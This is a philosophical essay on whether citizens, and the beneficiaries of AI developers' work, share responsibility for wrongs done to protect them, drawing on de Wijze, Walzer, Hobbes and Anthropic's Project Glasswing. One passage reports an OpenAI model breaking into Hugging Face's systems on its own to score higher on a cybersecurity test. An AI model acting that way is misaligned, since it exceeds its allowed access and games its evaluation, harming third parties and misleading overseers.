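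Babies have the same claim to protection as adults, and they benefit from it. A leader can commit a justified wrong for their good, but nobody thinks this makes them accessories to the wrong. De Wijze could answer that babies do not expect anything. In that case, an adult's responsibility has to come from her own state of mind or conduct, not from her claim to protection or the benefit she gets.

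### The stolen kidney

A patient with failing kidneys expects her surgeon to save her life. The surgeon cannot find a donor, so he takes a kidney from a man under anaesthetic for a different operation, and both patients survive. The surgeon acted for her good, made no money from it, and seriously injured one person to prevent another's death. She benefited, and she was right to expect the hospital to do its best for her. But she did not accept the theft, because she assumed that the kidney came from a willing donor.

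A defender of de Wijze can say that this leaves out part of what citizens expect. The patient imagined an honest source for her kidney, whereas citizens want protection even when every option involves some wrong. Suppose the surgeon tells her that no donor will appear in time, and that he can save her only by taking a kidney from someone who has not agreed. If she says she still expects him to save her, she has demanded a theft, because she knows he can't save her any other way. In this version, expecting protection does mean accepting the wrong that provides it.

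The difference is that she now knows what wrong saving her would involve and still insists. A citizen who knows only in general that politics sometimes offers nothing but bad options knows much less than she does, and is closer to a patient who knows that some hospitals somewhere have used stolen organs. To accept a wrong, a person needs to know roughly what kind of wrong it is and that no decent alternative would do. Many people who learned this would drop the demand. "Save me" normally carries an unspoken condition, such as "if you can do it without robbing anyone", and a person may not notice the condition until someone tells her how she would be saved.

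"Implicit consent" may mean only that reasonable citizens would agree if asked. Ronald Dworkin, writing about Rawls's theory of justice in 1973, objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If a man would have sold a painting for 100 dollars on Monday, before he learned its value, a court cannot make him sell it at that price on Wednesday. Even if the leader was right and everyone therefore ought to accept what he did, a dissenter who does not accept it has at worst made a moral mistake and has not joined in the act.

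### Protection at any cost

According to a famous story, Henry II of England asked in a rage in 1170 whether no one would rid him of Thomas Becket, the Archbishop of Canterbury. Four knights who heard about it went to Canterbury and killed Becket, and Henry later did penance for the death. Henry had not said how to get rid of Becket, but people still hold him partly responsible because he set no limits and could have guessed how armed men loyal to him would respond.

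A citizen who tells officials to keep her safe whatever it takes sets no limit on what they may do, so she can hardly complain afterwards that they went too far. In that sense she accepts more than someone who asks for protection within the law. But people rarely mean "whatever it takes" literally. A father who begs doctors to do anything to save his daughter does not want them to kill another child for a heart transplant.

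How a citizen treats her leaders is better evidence of what she accepts than what she says. Some voters throw out a government after any successful attack, however carefully it acted, and never ask how it prevented the others. This gives politicians good reason to think these voters will accept anything as long as they do not have to hear about it. Bellamy describes this by saying that a democratic leader may have dirty hands but must wear clean gloves. Nick argues that ignorance does not excuse citizens who choose not to know, and it should not prevent them from counting as having accepted the wrongs either.

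Someone who demands protection within the law has ruled out torture wherever the law forbids it. If her leaders torture a prisoner anyway, they act against her demand, so the demand is not evidence that she consented. If the law specifies how she may be protected, she may also have accepted those methods. De Wijze describes the view that police may deceive suspects because democratic institutions have approved and regulated this kind of deception in advance. A citizen who knows and supports those rules has accepted police deception, but not police violence.

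Laws can also permit wrongs. The city's law might allow every clause of the defence contract, including the 1-in-1,000 yearly risk to people abroad who had no say in the contract. Insisting on legal protection would then rule out nothing that matters to those people. To rule out the risk, a resident would have to ask for protection that does not endanger people who get nothing from it, and few people think to add this condition. Leaving it out does not show that she accepts the danger, because she may never have thought about it.

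### Whether benefiting is enough

De Wijze includes dissenters because they also benefit. But public benefits do not always reach everyone. Walzer's essay, reprinted in *Public Ethics*, describes the politician's projects as being for the benefit "not of each of us individually, but of all of us together". Torture that uncovers bombs in an apartment building saves the people inside and may do nothing for a farmer 300 kilometres away. The city's defence fits de Wijze's premise better because it lowers every resident's yearly risk of death, even though it saves only about five lives in an average year.

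Merely benefiting from a wrong does not make anyone responsible for it. A woman who inherits a house because a burglar killed her uncle has benefited from a murder, but nobody would call her an accessory. Philosophers who think that benefits can create obligations usually rely on the principle of fair play, which H. L. A. Hart stated in 1955. It holds that people who limit their freedom under the rules of a joint project have a right to the same restraint from others who benefit. If everyone else on a street stops watering their gardens in a drought so that the taps keep running, a man who waters his at night takes unfair advantage of them.

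John Rawls adopted a version of this principle in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) with two conditions. The arrangement must be just, and the person must have voluntarily accepted its benefits or taken advantage of the opportunities it offers.

Robert Nozick attacked the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines a neighbourhood where some residents find a public address system and assign each adult one day to entertain everyone by playing records, reading the news and telling funny stories. One man, who never agreed to this, sometimes opens his window and enjoys what he hears. His turn comes after 138 days. Nozick thinks the man has no duty to take it, since he might reasonably think that a year of occasional entertainment isn't worth a day of his time. Otherwise, people could put strangers in their debt by giving them things they never asked for, for example by throwing books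 into their houses and sending a bill.

Simmons thinks that Nozick's example shows the difference between receiving a benefit and accepting it. To accept a benefit, a person must either try to get it and succeed, or take it willingly and knowingly. Simmons describes a man called Jones who refuses to help his neighbours dig a well, then draws water from it at night. Jones has accepted the benefit and owes a share of the work. Simmons calls music that drifts through a window an open benefit, one that a person cannot avoid without considerable inconvenience. Someone accepts an open benefit only if she understands that other people's joint efforts produce it and thinks it worth what she must contribute. Simmons doubts that most citizens accept the state's benefits in this way, because many barely notice them or think of them as something they buy with their taxes.

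Protection from cyberattacks is also an open benefit. The protester cannot refuse it without leaving the city, and she thinks its burdens are too great, partly because some of them fall on people abroad. On Simmons's account, she receives the protection but has not accepted it.

George Klosko replies that some goods are so important that acceptance does not matter. In *The Principle of Fairness and Political Obligation* (1992), he argues that a person can owe a share of the burden of providing a good she merely received if the good is worth that burden to her, people need it for any acceptable life, and the scheme distributes benefits and burdens fairly. Nobody needs Nozick's broadcasts, so they do not create this obligation, but national defence and law and order can. Klosko presumes that everyone wants such goods, whatever else they want, so someone who refuses to contribute is leaving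 the burden to others.

This is a good answer to Nozick, but it isn't clear that the AI defence passes Klosko's test. Some form of cyber-defence may well be indispensable in a city whose hospitals run on computers. But this system prevents five deaths a year among a million people, and people in Britain lead acceptable lives even though the roads kill about 25 per million each year. Klosko's fairness condition and Rawls's requirement that the arrangement be just are harder to meet, because the outsider carries a burden and gets no benefit. Unless the city does something for the outsider, fair play may not oblige the protester to support the system.

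### Why a share of the cost is not a share of the blame

If Klosko is right that the protester owes her share, she owes it to the other residents, who paid for the defence while she benefited from it. If the defence costs the city 20 million dollars a year, an equal share is 20 dollars, and once she has paid it, the other residents have no complaint against her. But the outsider's complaint is about who decided to put her in danger.

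Suppose the managing agent for a building of 30 flats hires a cheap roofer to fix a leak, and the roofer dumps the old asbestos tiles in a farmer's field. Each owner owes a thirtieth of the repair bill, including the one who voted to hire somebody else. Each might also owe a thirtieth of the cost of cleaning up the field, since the illegal dumping kept the bill down. But the farmer has no reason to blame the owner who voted against hiring that roofer.

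Roadevin (2019), in *To Punish or to Forgive?*, defends "no-fault responsibility", under which people can hold someone to an obligation without blaming her. Roadevin applies it to politicians who get dirty hands through no fault of their own. The idea suits a dissenting citizen at least as well, since she did not even choose the act.

A defender of de Wijze could object that it is unfair for politicians to carry the burden of guilt alone while everyone else enjoys the results. This thought probably explains much of the appeal of democratic dirty hands. But guilt does not lessen when more people share it, so spreading it fairly would not relieve the politician. Citizens who want to be fair to a leader who acted for them can give him public support or pay his legal costs.

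### Causes and crowds

De Wijze says that citizens are causally linked to the wrong. Nick objects that none of de Wijze's reasons establishes this link. They concern the politician's motives, the citizens' gains and what citizens are right to expect, but not anything a citizen did to bring the act about. Someone who slept through the crisis would have expected protection as much as anyone, and the politician would have given the same order if that person had expected nothing. For Nick, a person is responsible for an outcome only if their action helped cause it, and an unexpressed expectation is not an action.

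Expectations can have effects once people voice them. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes a governing party losing ground to an anti-immigrant autocratic rival. The governing party's leaders, under pressure from opinion polls, may authorise illegal pushbacks of boats carrying hundreds of refugees. Some voters told pollsters that they wanted fewer arrivals, which is a goal, while others said that the navy should turn the boats back, which is a means that wrongs the refugees. If the leaders were following the polls, voters who asked for pushbacks helped to cause them. This partly answers Nick's objection, but only for citizens who spoke up, and each of them made a tiny difference.

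Nick also objects that de Wijze treats the public as one mass. If responsibility falls equally on everyone, a newspaper owner who campaigned for torture is as responsible as a voter who quietly approved of it, a woman who marched against it and a man with advanced dementia. Nick cites the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, who holds that a group's guilt implies nothing about the guilt of any particular member, which depends on that person's own situation. Gilbert even allows that a group could be to blame when none of its members is.

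The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy would confine shared responsibility to citizens who endorse an act while recognising that it is wrong. It excuses both those who think the leader should not have tortured anyone and those who think the torture was right in the circumstances and not immoral at all. Excusing the first group makes sense, but excusing the second is too generous, because someone who sees nothing wrong with torturing a child to make a parent talk supports the act more fully than someone who endorses it with horror. She may not have dirty hands in the technical sense, since she recognises no moral remainder, but that should not reduce her responsibility.

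### Victims who expect protection

Governments sometimes wrong their own citizens for the sake of public safety, and those citizens expect protection as much as anyone. Eggert (2023), in *Dirty Hands Defended*, mentions President Bush's order during the attacks of 11 September 2001 to shoot down any other planes that seemed to be hijacked. American passengers on such a plane would have been among the people the order was meant to protect. By de Wijze's argument, they would have implicitly consented to the order and been accessories to their own killing.

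That conclusion is absurd, and it also defeats the case for dirty hands. Eggert points out that the people harmed in these cases have neither waived nor forfeited their rights. Harming them is permissible only as the lesser evil. If expecting protection were real consent, the passengers would have waived their right not to be killed, so shooting them down would not wrong them and the rest of the public would have no wrong to share.

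Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a similar claim in 2006, when it struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked planes. The court said it was "an unrealistic fiction" to suggest that anyone who boards a plane presumably consents to being shot down in an emergency.

De Wijze could say that citizens consent only to wrongs against other people. Each citizen would then keep her own rights while giving away everyone else's, which she has no authority to do. A better reply is that expecting protection makes a person answerable for a wrong without waiving anybody's rights, including her own. This avoids the absurdity, but it abandons the ordinary meaning of consent, so de Wijze would need another reason to hold her answerable. Nick complains in *Do Dirty Handed Public Officials Owe Reparations* that writers on dirty hands have treated what is due to victims as an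 afterthought. This problem with consent is much easier to see if we start with the victims.

### A narrower argument

The patient who keeps insisting after she hears where the kidney will come from suggests how to repair the argument. On a narrower version, a citizen accepts a wrong that protects her if three conditions hold:

1. She knows roughly what the wrong is and who suffers it, or has taken care not to find out.
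2. She could ask for less protection, or for a cleaner way of providing it, at a cost she can bear.
3. She goes on demanding protection by that means, or by any means at all, and lets the people who decide know it.

This view keeps the most persuasive part of de Wijze's argument, which is that people cannot insist on complete safety and treat the methods as somebody else's business. It drops the claim that every citizen consents, and with it the claim that all citizens share responsibility equally. It also implies that citizens do not share responsibility for most secret acts, because a citizen cannot accept a wrong that officials have hidden from her unless she was avoiding the truth or had told them that any method was acceptable.

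A citizen who meets the conditions cannot honestly condemn an official for doing what she insisted on. The victims can also fairly resent her willingness to let them suffer for her safety. But losing the right to complain does not make her a participant in the official's act, just as someone who says they would have been glad of a robbery has not robbed anyone.

To make the citizen an accessory, the argument must also show that she contributed to the wrong. Kirby sketches how a defender might argue that citizens vote for officials, work for them and support them in other ways, and that they know or should know such officials will sometimes get dirty hands. On this version, the citizen's support connects her to the wrong, and her expectation matters because it shows that she knew what she was supporting.

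### The supporter and the protester

The supporter expects the city's hospitals and power stations to keep working. If that is all she expects, she has not accepted any risk to people abroad, even though she voted for the council. Suppose the council publishes the risk that the model will be stolen and offers residents the choice of having the developer guard it much better, which would raise taxes slightly and delay the defence by a year. She tells a public meeting that she wants the system now and that the danger to foreigners is not her concern. She then meets all three conditions. If a thief later uses the model to kill 500 people, she cannot honestly blame the council for taking a risk she urged it to take.

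The protester gets the same protection. She may owe a share of its cost if Klosko is right and the scheme is fair, but neither receiving the protection nor paying for it makes her an accessory. Expecting to be safe doesn't either, as long as she would give up some safety to avoid endangering strangers.

She might not be willing to do that. Suppose the council gives in and switches the system off, and the next year five residents die in an attack it would have stopped. If she accepts these deaths as a consequence of not endangering people abroad, or campaigns for a safer replacement, her position is consistent. If she demands that the councillors resign for failing to protect the city, although she knows that no other system could have protected it, she is demanding the protection she protested against.

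## Whether the argument carries over from governments to AI developers

The protester expects protection from her council, which voters elect and can remove, but the AI defence comes from a private company that nobody elected. De Wijze wrote about politicians, who have a duty to protect the public and may find that every option is morally objectionable in some way. If AI developers are in the same position, people who insist that developers protect them might share responsibility for the risks the developers take.

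### The careful developer at the frontier

The best case for treating developers like politicians begins with the claim that powerful AI is coming whatever any single company does. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes this claim in Claude's constitution, a document on how the models should behave. Business Today's *AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history* (2026) reports Anthropic's conclusion that developers who care about safety should stay at the frontier rather than leave it to less cautious rivals. Anthropic admits that its position is "peculiar", because it thinks AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history, "yet we are developing this very technology ourselves".

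Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build ...", and that good choices can make them very small. His strategy, which he calls a Race to the Top, is for Anthropic to show that responsible practices are possible and use market pressure to make other companies copy them. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and criticises these passages in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

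Combined with de Wijze's reasoning, the argument runs as follows:

1. Somebody will build AI that can do great damage, whether or not a careful developer does.
2. A careful developer with a leading model can protect people from attackers and from worse-run models.
3. It cannot do this without building a dangerous model of its own, which puts some people at risk.
4. People want the protection and would rightly complain if nobody provided it.
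5. They therefore share responsibility for the risk.

Amodei does not draw the last conclusion himself. Polls give the fourth step some support, since most Americans want AI to stay under human control and most want the United States to develop it faster than China.

William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years before resigning, describes the logic of racing in *Principles for the AGI Race* using two competitors, Alice and Bob. Alice does something that harms other people because it improves her chance of beating Bob, and she thinks the benefit to the world if she wins outweighs the harm. A politician with dirty hands also does something bad to prevent something worse. But the bombers in Walzer's case want to kill people, whereas Bob may be building the same technology as Alice because he is worried about her.

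De Wijze's argument applies to a developer only if the developer has a duty to protect people, cannot avoid doing wrong, and chooses the lesser evil. The people who benefit must also be those the argument holds responsible.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

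Anthropic said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access through Project Glasswing to companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. It promised up to 100 million dollars in free use of the model and gave 4 million dollars to open-source security groups. It said it was hurrying because "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely.

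By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version. Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for open-source flaws as of 2 November:

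| Stage | Flaws |
| --- | --- |
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some of those may be false alarms.

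The security firm VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes. Its article *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the result "a staggering failure" and notes that Anthropic's public ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and early November. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the two totals differ because VulnCheck counts the entries the ledger marks as fixed, while Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to the report. Anthropic's figure is the better measure of how many flaws maintainers have fixed. Neither figure includes what partners such as Microsoft fix in their own products, so both leave out much of the protection. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its article by advertising its own products.

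The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models and complains that Anthropic asks people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic, however, cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. If Schneier is right, Mythos added less danger than Anthropic suggested, but the public also depended less on Anthropic for defence.

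Anthropic did not keep such models from the public for long. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). *“I take responsibility”* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei later said Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months.

### A hazard the protector helped to create

Suppose a locksmith invents a key that opens almost every lock in the country. She keeps it in a safe, tells banks and hospitals which of their locks are weakest, and helps them fit better ones. The hospitals' patients are glad of the new locks, but it would be odd to conclude that they accepted the invention of the key. Nobody asked them about it, and by the time they heard of it, the only choice left was between old locks and new ones.

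People who install a security update that resulted from Glasswing are in the same position as the patients. They accept a repair, but they could not have chosen a world without Mythos, because Anthropic had trained it before announcing the programme.

Anthropic could reply that it did not create the hazard. The flaw in OpenBSD had existed for 27 years when Mythos found it, and a criminal or a hostile state might have found it first. Other companies were close to building models with similar capabilities. On this view, Anthropic is more like a laboratory that studies a virus already in circulation to make a vaccine, and a patient who takes the vaccine has no reason to object to the research.

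The strength of this reply depends on what would have happened without Anthropic. If rivals would have built an equally capable model a few months later and released it carelessly, Glasswing gave defenders time they would not otherwise have had. Ed Skoudis, who runs a company that tests computer security, takes this view in IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic’s AI assistance as boost for bug fixers* (2026), calling the programme "a chance for us to get ahead". But Anthropic also competes with those rivals, and Mowshowitz argues that its race towards more powerful AI induces them to race too. If so, Anthropic contributes to the danger that Glasswing is meant to protect people from.

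The protective work also creates a hazard. Nick Reese, who teaches at New York University, told IT Brew that a collection of undisclosed flaws would be extremely valuable to spies and criminals, and called it "a big target". Anthropic wrote in May that the period when people find flaws quickly but fix them slowly "presents new risks". According to its November figures, more than 4,000 of the flaws it had reported had no known patch.

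Volunteer maintainers also carry some of the burden. A few asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, assessed 34 of the reports he received from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability. Since October, maintainers have been able to request scans for themselves. A maintainer who requests a scan accepts the work of sorting through the results, but does not thereby agree to the training of the model that produced them.

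Developers can also harm people who have asked for nothing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) described how an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying on its own to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The test might have helped OpenAI make its models safer for everyone, including Hugging Face, but that does not mean Hugging Face had accepted the risk of a break-in.

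### Public office and private development

A police chief who learns of a planned bombing has a duty to act. She owes this to everyone in her district, including people who voted against the mayor who appointed her, and they can demand an explanation if she does nothing. Anthropic had no such duty when it trained Mythos. If it had spent the money on a better tool for writing advertisements, nobody could have complained that it had failed to protect them.

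A company can also choose whom to protect. Anthropic selected the organisations that got early access to Mythos, and Constantin reports that Amodei defended its decision to turn away firms controlled from China. That may be a sensible security policy, but a government could not treat part of its own population this way. A hospital outside the programme could ask Anthropic for help but had no right to it.

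De Wijze's politicians act for the public good rather than personal gain, while AI developers have mixed motives. Anthropic raised 81 billion dollars by selling shares to the public in November 2026, and it set a price for using Mythos Preview after the free credits ran out. Amodei, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), wrote that there are "literally trillions of dollars per year" to be made from AI, and he called this a trap because it makes the technology so hard to restrain. But politicians also want to win elections and enjoy power, and a surgeon who charges a high fee can still save a life. The profit motive makes a developer's judgement less trustworthy, but it doesn't prove that the developer has no intention of protecting people.

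A developer has two good replies to the complaint that it holds no public office. One is that people sometimes have a duty to protect others just because they can. A doctor who comes across a road accident should help, even though nobody appointed her. This kind of duty explains why Anthropic ought to warn software makers about the flaws it finds, but not why it may build a model that endangers people. In the same way, the doctor's duty to help would not entitle her to endanger people by speeding through towns looking for accidents.

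The other reply is that governments are too slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. If no public body can defend the world's software in time, a company that can may have to step in. This is plausible as an emergency measure, but people who take over a public task in an emergency normally hand it back when they can, and until then they should let others check what they do.

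Amodei accepts much of this. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he wants laws that require independent tests and place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Saunders goes further, saying that a decision to risk disaster should be made with the broadest and most legitimate authority circumstances allow, and should always involve people with no money or power at stake. In his account, OpenAI fell far short of this. When its staff discussed a framework for dangerous models, a senior executive asked whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release a system in the highest risk category. OpenAI committed not to release such systems unless it could reduce the risk, but its chief executive remained the main judge of whether a system was safe enough, and could overrule the advisory group.

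Developers therefore have some of the duties of a protector, but they don't hold the office that allows citizens to expect protection from them. The council in the city case does hold such an office, and a contract with it might bring the developer closer to holding one. Glasswing began with companies and foundations choosing to work together.

### Whether the wrong was unavoidable

Walzer's politician has less than a day before bombs that other people planted go off. No such deadline forced Anthropic to train Mythos when it did. Anthropic says the model's hacking ability came from its general skill at coding and reasoning, so a company that wanted the best coding model may not have been able to leave that ability out. But it could still have built the model later or improved its security first.

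Anthropic has since made a decision of this kind. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company would use the time to improve security and alignment (making AI systems behave in line with human values and intentions). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the delay would last longer if safety had not improved enough by January.

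Anthropic waited six weeks to meet a higher standard of its own, which suggests that it has at least some choice about when to train its models, despite competition. The delay did not obviously hurt the company, since its shares closed 15.9 per cent higher that day. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cautions that index funds had to buy the shares on the same day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

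According to the same article, the announcement may prove little, because nobody outside Anthropic can check when training would have begun or when it does begin. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying the training by more than a month. But a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk, so the article accepts that some delay took place.

Even a real delay may achieve very little. If Anthropic's competitors keep working, one of them may build dangerous AI at about the time Anthropic would have. Amodei himself says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

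Anthropic can therefore avoid imposing its own risk on people, but it can't do much by itself about the risk that other companies impose. Bernard Williams discussed a similar problem in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He objects to such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research more eagerly. Williams thought it too simple to say that George must obviously take the job. The other man's eagerness gives George a reason to accept, but George can still refuse, and if he accepts, the weapons he makes will be his own work.

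The public would also lose less from a refusal in Anthropic's case than in Walzer's. If the politician refuses to order the torture, nobody else can find the bombs. If Anthropic had not built Mythos, other companies could have helped to defend the world's software, and IT Brew notes that OpenAI already had an automated security tool. Their help might have come later or been worse, which would be a real loss, but a much smaller one than leaving everyone undefended.

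The companies could avoid much more of the danger if they slowed down together. They face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better for itself by continuing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone slowed. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), reprints a letter that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026. The signers wrote that every company is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace. In the same month, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed that the world delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

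So far governments have refused a coordinated slowdown. When Amodei called for one in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him. But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's president, Xi Jinping, called it a "Cold War playbook".

This is the developer's strongest evidence that it cannot escape the race. Someone who pleads necessity should also try to change the conditions that create it, and Amodei does campaign for laws that would block the training of dangerous models whose safety has not kept up. But he does not rely on necessity alone. He calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he expects great benefits from AI and believes that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether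 he would favour an indefinite pause if every country and company took part. If he would not favour one, he is taking a risk to gain something good, which may be justified, but not as a lesser evil that he was forced to choose.

The necessity that justifies a project can also end. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but left once it was clear that Germany would not get one. Saunders concludes from this that anyone in a race should write down in advance what would make them stop, and keep checking how close their rivals are. Amodei has promised to stop if he concludes that nobody can build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei has not explained how he would find out.

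### Whether it was the lesser evil

In the city case, the defence is expected to prevent 5 deaths a year and cause 0.5. The second figure rests on a stipulated 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a theft that kills 500 people. Real developers have no comparable number, because nobody has counted the thefts over a year across thousands of companies guarding such models. If one expert puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 20, the expected loss is 0.05 deaths a year on the first estimate and 25 on the second, which is five times the number prevented. The defence breaks even at 1 in 100, so it would have no net benefit if the true chance were ten times the stipulated one.

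Averaging the two estimates does not settle the dispute, because the result depends on how far the council trusts each expert, which is what people disagree about. If the council gives each expert equal weight, the average chance of theft is about 1 in 40 and the expected loss is about 12.5 deaths, nearly all of it from the pessimist's estimate. Even if the council trusted the optimist four times as much, it would still expect about 5 deaths.

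The benefits are uncertain too. Nobody knows how many attacks the 629 open-source patches prevented, because each flaw might otherwise have stayed hidden for another week or another 20 years. VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates among Anthropic's findings and warns that the longer a flaw goes unfixed, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix it first. It also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. The flaws may have been less dangerous than Anthropic suggested, or defenders may have fixed them in time.

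The uncertainty is worse when the possible loss is human extinction. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but he hesitates to condemn a project on that basis alone, because decision theorists still disagree about how to weigh very small probabilities of enormous losses. He puts the current risk from AI far higher, at well over 10 per cent, while Amodei believes that good choices can make it very small. No experiment can show which of them is right, so Häggström would make developers prove that the risk is small before they release a model.

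Saunders proposes that nobody should impose a serious risk on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. A benefit 1.1 times the harm is not enough, he says, though ten times might be if the people making the estimate are confident that it isn't off by a factor of ten. He would also want independent reviewers to check for bias. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Saunders can imagine accepting the test on that evidence. He doubts that anyone understands AI well enough to make an equally good calculation about its risks.

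Doing nothing is also a gamble, as a developer might point out, because refusing to act on uncertain figures leaves hospitals open to attack. Leaders constantly make decisions without reliable probabilities. But this is a much stronger reason to take modest precautions that help whichever estimate is right, such as guarding the model better, than to accept the risk.

Even if everyone agreed on the 1-in-1,000 figure, the sum would still count the lives of residents and people abroad as if one person gained and lost them all. John Rawls made this objection to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best total result. A man can reasonably put up with a painful operation to be healthy next year, but he can't make his neighbour have the operation for the sake of his own health.

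The size of a risk matters, but so does whether the people who bear it get anything in return. The risk to any one outsider may be tiny. If the thief could strike at any of 10 million people, each would have a 1-in-20-million chance of dying in a given year. People accept risks of that size all the time, and banning them would mean banning aeroplanes, which occasionally fall on people who have never flown. But those people could fly if they wanted, and they can usually claim compensation if a plane hits their house.

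Glasswing does more to protect outsiders than the city's defence does. A repair to OpenBSD or Firefox protects users in any country. Mythos also found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. But a patch protects only those who install it. Somebody whose old phone no longer receives updates gets nothing from the repair, and attackers can study the published repair to learn how to break into her phone.

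### Who benefits and who would be responsible

De Wijze can say that when a politician gets dirty hands to protect the country, the citizens benefit and should share the burden. Those citizens can be identified because a state has a list of them. Anthropic has customers, partners and shareholders, but when a company repairs a web browser, everyone who uses the browser benefits, and most of those users have never heard of Mythos.

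If benefiting from the repairs made people responsible for the model's risks, a schoolteacher in Kenya who uses Firefox would share responsibility for a decision Anthropic made in California. So would anyone a thief later attacked using the model, if their laptop had been up to date. De Wijze faces the same difficulty with citizens whose own government wrongs them, but only in some cases. With software it arises almost every time, because the people who need the defence would also suffer from the attack.

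A developer could say that this only shows how widely people share the benefits, and that it is unfair for one company to bear all the blame for a service to the whole world. But Anthropic chose to provide the service and to compete at the frontier, and it stands to earn a great deal of money. Amodei writes that AI companies should answer for harms they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, and that courts should divide responsibility according to fault. He does not ask the public to share the blame, and under his rule the teacher owes nothing.

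Glasswing's partners are closer to the citizens in de Wijze's argument than a partner bank's customers are, since those customers only wanted their money to be safe. The bank knew when it joined the programme that the model could attack as well as defend, asked to use it anyway, and could have declined. If its security chief had urged Anthropic to build an even stronger model and told the company not to worry about theft, she could hardly complain if somebody stole that model.

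## Whether the harm was done in the public's name

A lawyer who settles a lawsuit for a client acts in the client's name. She has to pay what he agreed to, even if she was on holiday when he signed, because she had authorised him to act for her. Many writers on dirty hands think voters authorise politicians in the same way. If so, a citizen could share responsibility for a wrong she never heard of and did nothing to bring about. By contrast, a bank's security chief who urges Anthropic to build a stronger model is encouraging the company, but Anthropic does not then act in the bank's name.

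### Hobbes's authors and actors

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes took the idea from the theatre. He called anyone who represents somebody else an actor, and the person who owns the actor's words and actions the author. He thought an author owns actions much as a person owns goods.

Hobbes used this idea to explain what a state is. People who fear one another agree, each with all the others, to authorise one man or assembly to act for them, so that they can live in peace and be protected from everyone else. Each subject is then the author of everything the sovereign does. A subject who accuses the sovereign of injustice is complaining about his own act, and if he punishes the sovereign, he punishes someone else for what he did himself. Modern writers similarly worry that citizens who share their leaders' dirty hands cannot punish those leaders.

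Hobbes held that people who voted against the sovereign also authorised its acts. He thought that by joining the assembly they tacitly agreed to accept the majority's choice, and that anyone who stayed out remained in a state of war, where others could kill him without injustice. Hobbes believed that promises made out of fear are binding, but few people now would say that a man who submits to avoid being killed has freely authorised anyone.

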